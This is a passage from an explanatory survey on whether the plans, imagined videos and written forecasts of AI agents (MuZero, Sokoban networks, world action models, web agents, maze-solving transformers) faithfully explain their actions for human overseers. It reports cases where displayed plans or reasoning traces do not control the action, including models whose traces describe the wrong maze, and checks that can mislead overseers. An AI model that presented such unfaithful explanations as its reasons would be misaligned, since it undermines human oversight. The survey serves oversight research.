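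The search may not change the action even when it examines the alternatives. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network alone. He and colleagues found that search improved scores substantially on their three tasks, but some of the gain may have come from the value network. An interface could show whether the search changed each decision by displaying the policy network's first choice beside the action the search selected. If the two are the same, the rollouts may have confirmed a decision the agent would have made without them.

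Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined MuZero's hidden states by training it together with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games. Adding the decoder changes the training, so the pictures come from a slightly different agent, but its scores were broadly similar. The decoded Go boards stayed accurate for several steps and were blurry after 20. The Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not recover the ball even from the real screen, so an overseer watching that rollout would not see the ball.

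They also decoded an entire search tree for Gomoku. It contained impossible futures, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, and futures in which play continued after one side had won. The values of these states were often reasonable, and on average they remained accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game, so the nonsensical branches did little harm to the choice of move. Removing them from the display would make the explanation more plausible but slightly less faithful.

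Averaging helps explain how MuZero can play so well with a model like this. When Guei and colleagues averaged the values along a path in Go and Gomoku, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, so the average was more accurate than the individual values. Averaging had limits, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search grew to thousands of simulations. A single branch can be wrong in ways that the average isn't, which is another reason to distrust it.

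### Whether the agent follows the branch it shows

Even so, one branch can be a good forecast of the agent's behaviour. Chung and colleagues studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained a separate neural network to predict MuZero's next five actions. Given only the current state and action, the network got all five right 40% of the time. When it also received the rollout that MuZero's search had visited most, its accuracy rose to 87%.

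The 87% measures the predictor's accuracy, not how often MuZero followed the rollout exactly. Chung and colleagues warn that MuZero may depart from the rollout, because it searches again at every step and may find a better plan. For the delivery robot, a screen that shows the lift route at 9:00 may be out of date by 9:01. Chung and colleagues also used a different world model from the original MuZero's, one trained to predict the whole game screen, so the rollouts were much easier to read.

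They compared this with simulating agents that don't search, by running each agent's policy in a separately trained world model. When the model was accurate, these simulations predicted the agents' actions even better than MuZero's own rollouts did. When the researchers made the models worse, for example by shrinking them until they predicted boxes passing through walls, accuracy generally fell less for the agents that searched. A bad simulation can put a policy in situations it never met in training, where it behaves strangely. A planning agent's flawed rollout can still help predict its action, because the agent used that rollout to choose it.

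### A planner whose reasons are readable

The problems with MuZero come from hidden states, long searches and values that stand in for the distant future. Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, avoids most of them by having the robot plan with a few quantities that people understand. The robot must reach a goal in a building that it has only partly seen. Its options, called subgoals, are the openings that lead into unexplored space, such as a doorway or a hallway. From a camera image, a neural network estimates three quantities for each one: the chance P that it leads to the goal, the cost R₁ of reaching the goal if it does, and the cost R₂ of exploring and turning back if it doesn't. With D as the distance to the opening, the planner computes

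expected cost = D + P × R₁ + (1 − P) × (R₂ + cost of the best remaining option)

Suppose the delivery robot is in a new building. A doorway 2 metres away has a 20% chance of leading to the lab, which would then be 20 metres further on. A dead end would add 10 metres. A hallway, 5 metres from both the robot and the doorway, certainly leads to the lab after another 30 metres. The distance is 5 + 30 = 35 metres if the robot tries the hallway first. If it tries the doorway first, the distance is on average 2 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (10 + 35) = 42 metres, so it takes the hallway. The two options tie when the doorway's chance is 48%. The robot can therefore answer "why not the doorway?" with "I thought it was 20% likely to lead to the lab, and I would have tried it if I had thought it more than 48% likely."

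Stein generates such answers by adjusting the neural network in small steps until the planner selects the user's alternative. The explanation lists the changes in the quantities that mattered most, usually four. The planner ranks subgoals using these same quantities, so the explanation passes the test of causal dependence. It also includes the user's alternative, or foil, which a single branch from a tree search leaves out.

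Stein trained the planner with the same procedure, treating each training example as one step towards an explanation. Over 1,000 trials in simulated university buildings, the average journey was 9.1% shorter than with a simple planner that treats unseen space as empty. With a version trained without the explanation step, it was 5.1% shorter. In mazes where a green path marked the way, the reductions were 23.2% with the explanation step and 1.3% without it. The maze comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Stein deliberately weakened the other part of the training there. Stein notes that at full strength that part would have been enough by itself.

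Stein also tested whether a single explanation could correct bad behaviour, using the 50 building trials in which the trained planner did worst relative to the simple one. At one bad decision in each trial, the software generated an explanation of why the robot had not taken the correct option, then kept the changes that the explanation described. With four quantities, this succeeded in 37 of the 50 trials and cut the average distance from 124 to 94. With all the quantities, it succeeded in 43 and cut the distance to 93. The simple planner averaged 85 on these trials, so the corrections recovered most of the loss.

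This is strong evidence that the explanations refer to things that control the robot, but it has some gaps. One neural network produces all the quantities, so adjusting it also changes quantities that the explanation doesn't list. The planner may do better if it overestimates the chance that an opening leads to the goal, because missing a route can make the trip much longer, and a user would then misread "90% likely" as a real probability. The explanation doesn't cover how the network got 20% from a picture of a doorway. The cost formula assumes that the building has no loops, but most real buildings have them. A program that knew the whole map chose when to intervene, so the study doesn't show whether people could use the explanations.

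### Plans inside networks that nobody designed to plan

Programmers wrote the search procedure in all the planners so far. Some networks seem to develop one during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no world model and no instruction to plan. The best-studied example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a network that plays Sokoban. Its internal numbers form a grid that matches the squares of the board, and the network updates them several times before each move. It solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move, which made researchers suspect that it was planning.

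In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and improved when the agent had extra time.

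A readable plan could still be a by-product that the network ignores, as the messages from an ordinary decoder were in the duck-finding agent. Bush and colleagues therefore edited it. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the internal numbers to mean "never" along the short route and to point towards the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions:

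| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan clearly influences the agent. But the random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between edits, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network near the short route.

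Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read another DRC network's plan directly from individual channels, without probes. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. A high number in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that carry the plan cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

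Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next action by editing the plan. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for the probe. These figures aren't comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who measured whole puzzles instead of single moves. Taufeeque and colleagues say that probes also draw on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore give an accurate forecast and still misidentify which parts of the network control the agent.

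Their most useful finding for an overseer is how the agent chooses between routes. The channels extend each route a few squares at a time, and when two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Short routes usually win because they connect the box to the target first. The training reward penalised every extra step, but the researchers found no measure of route length in the plan. They could even make the agent take the longer of two routes by exploiting the way routes compete. An overseer who saw the short route in the decoded plan would naturally conclude that the agent had compared lengths. The plan drives the action, but it doesn't show the competition that decided the route.

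## Robots that generate a video of the future before acting

The networks that play Sokoban keep their plans in internal numbers that researchers had to decode, but some newer robots generate their plans as video. Before moving, the robot produces a video of the next few seconds, in which its arm picks up a cup or folds a towel. It runs a *world action model*, a robot policy that learns to predict both future video and actions. Overseers can understand the video without special training, but whether it explains the action depends on how the designers connected the two. In one common design, they are not connected when the robot acts.

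### Three ways to connect video and action

Most world action models build on a video generator that has already learned from large collections of ordinary video. The generator works by *denoising*, which means that it starts from random noise and adjusts it in steps until a clean clip remains. During training, the software mixes a real clip y with noise ε:

yₜ = (1 − t)y + tε

Here t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to predict the difference ε − y. When the robot runs, the software repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference, which moves the noise towards a clean clip. The same procedure can generate a *chunk* of actions, such as the next 32 commands to an arm. The robot carries out the chunk, takes a new camera image and starts again.

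Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, compare three ways to connect the two:

- Video and action together: the software denoises both at once, and the action can draw on the unfinished video at every step.
- Video first: the software generates the video, and an *inverse dynamics model* then works out which actions would bring it about.
- Video in training only: the network practises predicting video while it learns, but generates only actions when the robot runs.

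The video-first design splits the problem into two factors:

p(video, actions | image, instruction) = p(video | image, instruction) × p(actions | image, instruction, video)

The first factor doesn't contain the actions, so the video shows what the robot should bring about. This makes it closer to a goal than to a forecast of what a particular action would do. An overseer can learn from the video what the robot's actions will do only if the second network finds actions that produce the pictured future.

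Yuan and colleagues' model, Fast-WAM, uses future video only in training. It represents images, video and actions as small blocks of numbers called tokens. A mask lets the action tokens draw information from the current camera image but not from the future video, even in training. When the robot runs, the software leaves out the future video tokens.

An engineer could still switch the video branch back on and show the result to an overseer. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026), for example, adapts Fast-WAM to generate the futures its planner needs, and notes that Fast-WAM does not normally run this way. In normal use, a decoded video does not affect the action, so replacing it with an unrelated video would not change how the arm moves. The video might still predict the robot's behaviour well, because the video and the action come from the same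 camera image and the same training.

### Dropping the video

Yuan and colleagues built all three designs from the same parts, along with a version of Fast-WAM that never learned to predict video. They tested them on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboTwin (more than 50 tasks for a two-armed robot) and LIBERO (40 tasks):

| Design | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Video in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
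| Video and action together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video at all | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping video generation when the robot acts barely lowered scores, while removing video prediction from training lowered them by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. The gap was wider when a real robot folded towels, where the version with no video training succeeded only 10% of the time, far less often than the other three. Fast-WAM also took 190 milliseconds to choose a chunk of actions, compared with 810 for the video-first design. Yuan and colleagues suggest that predicting video may help mainly through what the network learns during training.

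The designs perform very differently on some tasks, but the gains and losses nearly cancel out, so their averages are similar. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in about 94% of trials, compared with 51% and 54% for the two designs that generate video. It moved a stapler onto a pad in about 71% of trials, compared with 83% and 87% for the other two.

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They used the same video generator and an action network of the same size, but trained on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of a real robot arm in 564 scenes. They then tested the robots on three tasks in simulation and three on a physical arm, using tasks and environments absent from the training data. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the video-first design in 96.7%. On the physical arm, they succeeded in 13.3% and 80.0%,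 respectively.

Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or abandoned the right object after missing a grasp. When told to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three. The video-first robot placed all three in 85% of trials.

This doesn't mean that the tasks require an imagined future. In the same simulations, π0.5 succeeded 65% of the time. It is a vision-language-action model, a type that turns images and an instruction into actions, sometimes after writing out a plan, but without generating video. It also had the benefit of earlier training on robot data. A safer conclusion is that Fast-WAM's action network had not learned enough from its training data to do the tasks well without the video.

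### Altering the imagined future

Both studies compare separately trained robots, so a difference in success could come from training rather than from the video the robot generates when it acts. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* by altering the imagined future inside working policies while leaving the current camera image unchanged. They used two designs in which the action can draw on the video.

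One intervention mixed noise into the future frames, at up to 50% strength. The other reversed time by swapping the two blocks of numbers that encode the future. Tang and colleagues ran both on *in-distribution* tasks, where conditions resemble those in training, and on *out-of-distribution* tasks, which differ in such things as camera angle, lighting and layout. At full strength, the effects were:

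| Change to the future | Conditions | Change in actions | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | both | under 1% | not substantial |
| Reversed order | in-distribution | 2.3–2.4% | 6–11% |
| Reversed order | out-of-distribution | 12.8–14.4% | 24–32% |

The video therefore influences the action in these designs, much more so in unfamiliar conditions. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared separately trained robots. Using the video of the future to choose actions raised success by about 15–16% out-of-distribution and lowered it by 2–4% in-distribution. On recordings of real robots, a design that used the video also predicted the next actions slightly better than one that didn't.

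This largely reconciles the other two studies. Yuan and colleagues tested robots mostly in conditions like those in training, where the current image is usually enough to identify the right action. Kapoor and colleagues tested robots in new surroundings. The video generator has learned from far more scenes than the robot data contain, so it can often generate a sensible next step where the action network alone would fail. On LIBERO tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found Fast-WAM only one point behind the video-first design (96.9% against 97.9%), but the gap grew to seven points (44.5% against 51.6%) after they altered the objects, positions or instructions.

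A seven-point gap is still much smaller than the 87-point gap on DROID. Kapoor and colleagues think one reason is that DROID's recordings are more varied, so the same starting image could lead to many futures and the policy needs some indication of which one to pursue. Results also differ on whether training on video prediction helps. Tang and colleagues found that it raised success from 78.0% to 81.2% out-of-distribution but lowered it in-distribution, whereas Yuan and colleagues found a clear benefit in-distribution.

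This pattern partly helps overseers, because the video has the most influence on the robot's choice when the robot faces something new, which is when people are most likely to want an explanation. During routine work, though, a sensible video may have had little influence.

### What a viewer notices and what the policy uses

Suppose the delivery robot must use its arm to put a parcel on a bench beside a glass beaker, and its video shows the arm curving around the beaker. A viewer would naturally conclude that the robot is avoiding the glass, and might approve similar jobs near other fragile objects. But the policy may take only the order of movements (reach, lower, release) from the video, and the arm could be curving because it always approached from that side in training. The robot would then follow the path shown in the video, but not for the reason the viewer assumed.

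The noise result makes this a realistic worry. If a policy acts almost the same way when the imagined frames lose fine detail, the detail a viewer studies is poor evidence of what controlled the action. A high-resolution video could make the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

But the experiment doesn't prove that the policy ignores the beaker. A large object may still be recognisable under 50% noise, and Tang and colleagues kept each channel's average and spread the same. Policies that denoise video and action together also use the video while it is still partly noise, so they have probably learned to tolerate noise. Reversing the order has a different weakness, because the policy was never trained on reversed futures. A reversed future could disrupt the arm without making it follow the new order. The random edits to the Sokoban networks raised the same problem.

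A better test would replace the generated video with another that is equally clear and sensible. An experimenter could keep the camera image fixed and substitute a video in which the arm passes on the other side of the beaker. If the arm then takes that path, the video controls the route. The experimenter could also erase the beaker from the generated video but leave it in the camera image. If the arm still curves, the beaker in the video wasn't the reason, although the one in the camera image might be.

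Until researchers run such tests, an overseer has better grounds for relying on the sequence of events in a video than on its details.

### Whether the future arrives as shown

The robot normally carries out the commands it generated alongside the video, so it keeps to its plan for a few seconds almost automatically. Plan adherence can still fail if the commands don't match the motion in the video, for example if the arm passes to the left of a beaker when the video shows it passing to the right. Forecast accuracy can fail if the arm moves as shown but the world responds differently, for example if a parcel slips. Comparing the video with what happened detects both failures but doesn't distinguish between them.

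Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, made this comparison for two models, Cosmos-Policy, which generates video and action together, and LingBot-VA, which generates the video first. They call the result *action-state consistency*:

consistency = exp(−0.1 × d)

Here d is the average squared difference between the predicted and real frames, measured on the compressed numbers the models use to represent images. A perfect prediction scores 1.

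Successful attempts usually scored higher than failed ones. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Ruan and colleagues found that successes averaged 0.76 standard deviations higher than failures for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 higher for LingBot-VA. They also reported an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. These AUCs overstate how well the method works, because they include only tasks where successes had the higher average score.

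On the remaining tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts scored higher than successful ones. The usual cause was what Ruan and colleagues call *background collapse*, in which the robot stalls, its video shows an almost motionless scene, and the real scene stays motionless too. For example, a stalled robot with a d of 0.5 would score 0.95, while a robot lifting a parcel with a d of 2 would score 0.82. Across all attempts, the score tended to fall as the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.35.

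A high score can mean either that the robot predicts its situation accurately or that it has stopped attempting the task. An interface could help overseers tell these apart by also showing how much movement the video predicted. Because the software can compute the score only after the robot has acted, the score is more useful for flagging mistakes than for approving actions. In one example, a robot's video showed an open door as closed, and the robot chose its action accordingly and got stuck. A low score would alert an overseer to that kind of mistake before the robot starts its next chunk of actions.

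The developers of Cosmos 3, a family of models that handle language, images, video, sound and actions, ran a similar check. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a robot policy, trained only on DROID, that generates video and action together. The researchers ran each predicted chunk in a simulator called RoboLab and compared the simulator's video with the predicted one. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for brightness values between 0 and 1 is

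PSNR = −10 log₁₀(average squared error)

The result was 23.19 decibels for a camera to the left of the robot and 17.33 for a camera on its wrist. These correspond to typical errors of about 7% and 14% of the brightness range. The wrist camera's view is harder to predict because the camera moves with the arm and reveals things that were out of view.

NVIDIA considers this strong consistency, but the measure gives little weight to the parts of the picture that an overseer cares about. Suppose a parcel fills 0.5% of the image, and the video shows it in the gripper when it has fallen. The video is wrong both where it shows the parcel and where the parcel really is, which together make up 1% of the image. If those pixels are off by half the brightness range, the average squared error is 0.0025 and the ratio is 26 decibels. A video whose only error was failing to show the fall would therefore score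 better than the Cosmos 3 policy did.

### When an action agrees with its own video

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) describes WISE, a system that checks whether a proposed action matches the motion in the video the robot generated, before the robot moves. A separate inverse dynamics model uses the video to estimate the commands that would have produced that motion. WISE then compares these estimates with the robot's proposed commands.

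The score is the average of two numbers. The first is exp(−L), where L is the average difference between the two sets of arm commands, in standard deviations. The second is the share of steps on which the two sets agree about whether the gripper is open or closed. If the arm commands differ by 0.5 standard deviations on average and the gripper commands agree on 28 of 32 steps, the score is (0.61 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.74.

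This would catch a video that shows the arm passing to the right of the beaker while the commands send it left, but it cannot catch a parcel that slips, because the video and the commands can match perfectly even when the predicted future never happens. Ahmed and colleagues say their score describes an internal property of the prediction, not its agreement with the world. In one of their examples, a robot predicted that a banana would stay near its gripper and then knocked the banana away. In another, a pot of yogurt moved much further in the video than in reality. An overseer who reads "consistent" on a screen could easily take it to mean "likely to come true".

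In WISE, this check is one of three. The system generates four candidates, each with its own video and action, and scores them on whether the commands are smooth and within the robot's limits, whether they match the video, and how much progress the last imagined frame shows. It then carries out the candidate with the highest total score. This raised a small Cosmos 3 model's success rate from 6% to 24% on RoboLab, and another model's from 75.1% to 78.3% on LIBERO.

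Choosing by internal agreement alone succeeded in 8 of 50 attempts (16%) on RoboLab, compared with 3 for the robot without any selection. With so few successes, the evidence is limited. A rival method that ignores the action and picks the future most like the other candidates succeeded in 9. These results suggest that internal agreement helps avoid bad candidates, but they don't establish that a consistent video is accurate.

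### Choosing among several futures

When a robot generates several candidates, the videos can determine its action even if the action network ignores them completely. For example, the software might compare four videos and choose the action whose video shows the most progress. An experimenter could test this by altering the last frame of the selected video so that the parcel is on the floor. That video's progress score should fall, and the software should select another candidate.

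The rejected candidates are also useful to an overseer, because the robot actually compared the runner-up with the option it chose. The scores can show which consideration decided the choice. In Ahmed and colleagues' records from RoboLab, removing the progress score would have changed 47% of the selections, while removing the agreement score would have changed 17%. An interface could run the same calculation for each decision and report, for example, that the robot chose the left-hand route because its video showed more progress. The progress score comes from another neural network, though, so the explanation would not cover why that network scored the video as it did. The four candidates may also not include the alternative the overseer has in mind.

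A robot's reason for selecting a future is not always informative. Ruan and colleagues tested a method that generates eight futures, averages them and picks the one closest to the average. A faithful explanation would be "this future was the most typical of the eight", but an overseer would learn nothing about the beaker from it. The method raised success from 90.2% to 93.0% on RoboTwin. On RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, success rose from 66.6% to 67.3%, a difference well within chance variation for 1,200 trials.

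### Whether video models track causes

To answer a question about an action the robot did not consider, the model would have to predict what that action would cause. *Kairos* (2026), which describes another world action model, proposes testing this by having the robot carry out several different actions from the same starting state and checking whether the model predicted a different, correct outcome for each. The developers list this test as future work and warn that a model may copy common actions without understanding their consequences.

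Tests on general video generators give reason for caution. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off a chain of others, such as falling dominoes. They gave nine video generators the first frame and a description of each scene, then compared the generated motion with the simulator's. Their measure divides the area where both videos show motion by the area where either does, so a perfect match would score 1.

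The generators' average score was 0.194 when timing was ignored and 0.043 when the motion also had to happen at the right moment. They roughly predicted where things would move, but not how events would unfold. Allowing for videos that ran early, late or at the wrong speed raised the second average only to 0.063. The 5-billion-parameter generator that Fast-WAM and iWAM build on was among the weaker ones, scoring 0.149 without timing and 0.027 with it. The Cosmos 3 model scored 0.252 and 0.043.

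Li and colleagues also deleted, moved or resized one object at a time, or changed its mass, then checked 225 pairs of videos. A good model would change the events that depend on the object and leave the rest alone. The generators did poorly at both. Some produced almost the same video after a change that should have altered the outcome. The researchers also looked for the first mistake in each of 90 videos. In 84.4% of them, it was a basic failure, either objects that did not stay consistent or an expected event that never occurred.

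These results probably understate how well a world action model predicts its own routine movements, because the generators were general-purpose, with no extra training on a particular robot, and a long chain of collisions is harder to predict than an arm putting down a parcel. The results are more relevant to unusual questions, such as whether the beaker would have fallen if the arm had gone straight across the bench. A video of the beaker falling would be a convincing reason for the detour, but the model might generate much the same fall for a heavy steel beaker. As with MuZero, the model may be worst at predicting the alternatives an overseer asks about.

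### Faster robots with nothing to show

Generating a video can make a robot pause for most of a second before each chunk of actions, so designers have a strong reason to remove this step. Kapoor and colleagues removed it in their own system, iWAM, and kept most of the benefit.

Ordinary denoising takes many passes through the video network. iWAM learns a shortcut that covers the whole distance in one:

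future = noise − v(noise)

Here v is the average difference between noise and future along the path. The shortcut also works in reverse. During training, the software takes the future that a human demonstrator produced and finds the corresponding noise. It then runs the video network once from that noise, and the action network learns to choose the demonstrator's actions from the numbers inside the video network. When the robot runs, the software starts from random noise, makes a single pass and reads those internal numbers without producing the video.

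iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated trials in new environments, close to the 96.7% of the video-first design. On the physical arm, a version with a faster action network scored 85.0%, slightly above the video-first design's 80.0%, and it responded about six times as fast. Matching the noise to the demonstrator's future was essential, since a version without that step succeeded in less than 3% of the simulated trials. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the policy needs to know which of several possible futures it is pursuing, such as left of the beaker or right of it, and doesn't need a detailed picture.

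This fits the finding that policies tolerate noise in their imagined frames, but it leaves the overseer with nothing to watch. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models* that designs that pass internal numbers to the action network are harder to inspect. With these designs, an overseer may be unable to tell whether the policy is using information about the future or only features that happen to correlate with the task.

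An engineer could probably recover a rough picture by letting the network finish its pass, subtracting v from the noise and decoding the result. This picture should be more informative than a video from a separate model, because it would come from the same internal numbers that guided the action. But it would be a by-product, so editing it would not change how the arm moves.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested a compromise that uses the shortcut to generate an approximate future in one pass, then makes a second pass to choose an action based on that future. This version succeeded in 92.5% of the simulated trials, about as often as iWAM. The extra pass makes it slower than iWAM, but it produces a future that the action depends on and that software could decode for an overseer.

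## Plans and simulations written out by language models

An agent built on a large language model can write its forecast in plain English, which an overseer can read without a decoder. Before clicking a link, for example, the agent might write that the link will open a page of computer accessories. But language models write fluently whether or not the text affects what they do next, so a forecast can easily be plausible without being faithful. Its faithfulness depends largely on whether ordinary code or the language model itself turns the forecast into an action.

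### Describing each option and picking the best

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. Trial and error is risky there, because an agent can't always undo an order it has submitted. WebDreamer therefore simulates its options first:

1. A language model proposes several actions, then drops the ones that seem irrelevant.
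2. For each remaining action, a language model describes how the page would change.
3. A language model rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The software averages the ratings over several simulations.
4. The software carries out the action with the highest average.

In symbols, with o as the current page and a as a possible action:

chosen action = the a that maximises score(sim(o, a))

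In one example, the agent could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" had the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicked it.

In the last step, ordinary code chooses the action from the scores, which guarantees that the scores determine the action, as they do for robots that choose among several imagined videos. But the scores may not depend on the forecasts. The language model might rate "click Electronics" highly just because the action sounds sensible.

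Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the simulation and having the model rate the proposed actions directly. This version did slightly better than an agent that simply acts, but much worse than the full WebDreamer. The descriptions therefore improved the agent's choices overall, but the result doesn't show which description decided any particular click.

Coverage is better than for most agents in earlier sections, because the software keeps a forecast and a score for every option it compared. An overseer who asks "why not Office Products?" can read both. The scores can still mislead. Suppose the delivery robot worked this way, and all its lift forecasts ended in a completed delivery and scored 1. If one corridor forecast in fifty had the robot waiting behind trolleys and scored 0.5, the corridor would average 0.99 and the robot would take the lift. Yet the corridor is faster on average,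 at 8.4 minutes against 9 for the lift, even with a 2% risk of a 20-minute delay. An overseer who read the forecasts would probably assume that the robot had compared the times, when it had only compared how often each route went smoothly.

With GPT-4o, WebDreamer raised success on a set of 100 tasks on real websites from 26% to 37%, a good result for its time. But it looked only one step ahead in these tests, so an overseer would get a forecast of the next page and not of the whole route to the goal. Its advantage shrank when it looked two or three steps ahead. The model tended to simulate clicks on things that the predicted page would not contain, so every option began to look promising.

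Extra training can make written forecasts much more accurate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that language models trained on a particular text game predict its next state correctly about 99% of the time. Accuracy is much lower on open-ended tasks such as online shopping, and models often fail to predict hidden side effects that spread through a company's systems. An overseer would especially want to know about those side effects before approving an action.

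### Leaving the choice to the language model

WebDreamer makes its final choice in code, but not all of its successors do. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes an agent that simulates calls to software tools, such as a request for a list of networks, and revises its plan based on the simulated replies. A fixed algorithm can then pick the plan with the best simulated reward, so a large enough change to the rewards must change the plan. Alternatively, a language model can read the simulations and pick a plan, but its choice need not depend on them. The saved simulations could look identical in both cases, so an overseer needs to know which method the agent used.

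*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes a mixture of the two. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a judge reads the simulated result of each proposed action and gives a confidence rating with a reason. If every rating is below a threshold, the software sends the reasons back to the language model, which proposes new actions. A bad enough forecast therefore blocks an action, but how the reasons affect the new proposals depends on the model.

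Other agents simulate inside their own reasoning. Dyna-Mind, also covered in the survey, first learns from examples in which an agent simulates several actions, compares the results and chooses one. It then practises in the real environment and learns from the differences between its forecasts and what happened. In Dyna-Mind's experiments, agents with better simulations also completed more tasks. This is some evidence that the simulations guide the agents' actions, but a more capable model could be better at both simulating and acting without using one for the other.

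*Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes this kind of design as changing the policy from π(a|s) to π(a|s,ẑ), where ẑ is the agent's forecast. The new expression means only that the policy receives the forecast as an input. A neural network can still learn to give the forecast almost no weight, much as some robots barely changed their movements when researchers added noise to their imagined video.

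*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* shows that the connection between simulation and action can be weak when simulation is optional. The researchers gave nine models access to a simulator in four kinds of task, including navigation and box-pushing puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct. GPT-5 used it in 21% of cases, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it almost every time, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average success in all four kinds of task.

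The agents often discounted the simulated results and became more confident in their original, incorrect beliefs. They also tended to simulate one idea to confirm it instead of comparing several. Newer models may use simulators better, but an accurate simulation followed by an action is still weak evidence that the simulation led to the action. Some agents leave even less to examine. FOREAGENT, described in the survey, predicts which of two machine-learning programs will perform better without simulating either.

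### Search traces that software can check

Reasoning in ordinary English is hard to check because one sentence can have several reasonable interpretations. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by training language models to write out a search in which software can verify every step.

The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The search method, A\* (pronounced "A star"), keeps a list of cells to explore and always explores the cell with the lowest

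f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the number of columns plus the number of rows between n and the goal. A cell that is 4 steps from the start, with 3 columns and 2 rows to go, has f = 4 + (3 + 2) = 9. The software writes "create" when it adds a cell to the list and "close" when it explores one, along with the cell's coordinates and its values of g and h. These entries, in order, form the *trace*.

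Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, its A\* trace and the correct route. Given a new maze, the model writes its own trace and then a route. One model learned from mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. Another learned from random mazes that can contain loops, like those in an earlier project, Searchformer.

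A separate program, the validator, replays each trace and marks it invalid if even one step is illegal, such as entering a wall or exploring a cell that was never on the list. To be valid, the trace must also reach the goal and lead to the same route that the model gives as its answer.

The researchers also trained models on *swapped* traces. They kept each maze and its correct route but inserted the trace from a different maze. Finally, they gave all the models further training with reinforcement learning, which improved their routes. The table covers 1,000 new mazes of the kind each model had trained on, and counts valid traces only among the correct routes:

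| Training | Wilson: correct routes | Wilson: valid traces | Searchformer-style: correct routes | Searchformer-style: valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Matching traces, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Swapped traces, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

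Even with matching traces, almost a fifth of the correct routes in Searchformer-style mazes came after an invalid trace. Traces were also valid less often on harder problems. In mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, a model trained on less data found the route 16.2% of the time, and barely half of those correct routes had valid traces.

Models trained on swapped traces wrote a search through some other maze, often from the wrong starting point, and still gave a correct route through the maze they were given. On Wilson mazes they did about as well as the models with matching traces (83.3% against 79.9%), and on Searchformer-style mazes they did much better. A model trained on Wilson mazes and routes without traces succeeded only 10% of the time, so learning to write traces helped a lot even when they were about the wrong maze. When the researchers swapped only some of the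 traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share grew, so they suggested that it matters more that traces are consistent than that they are correct.

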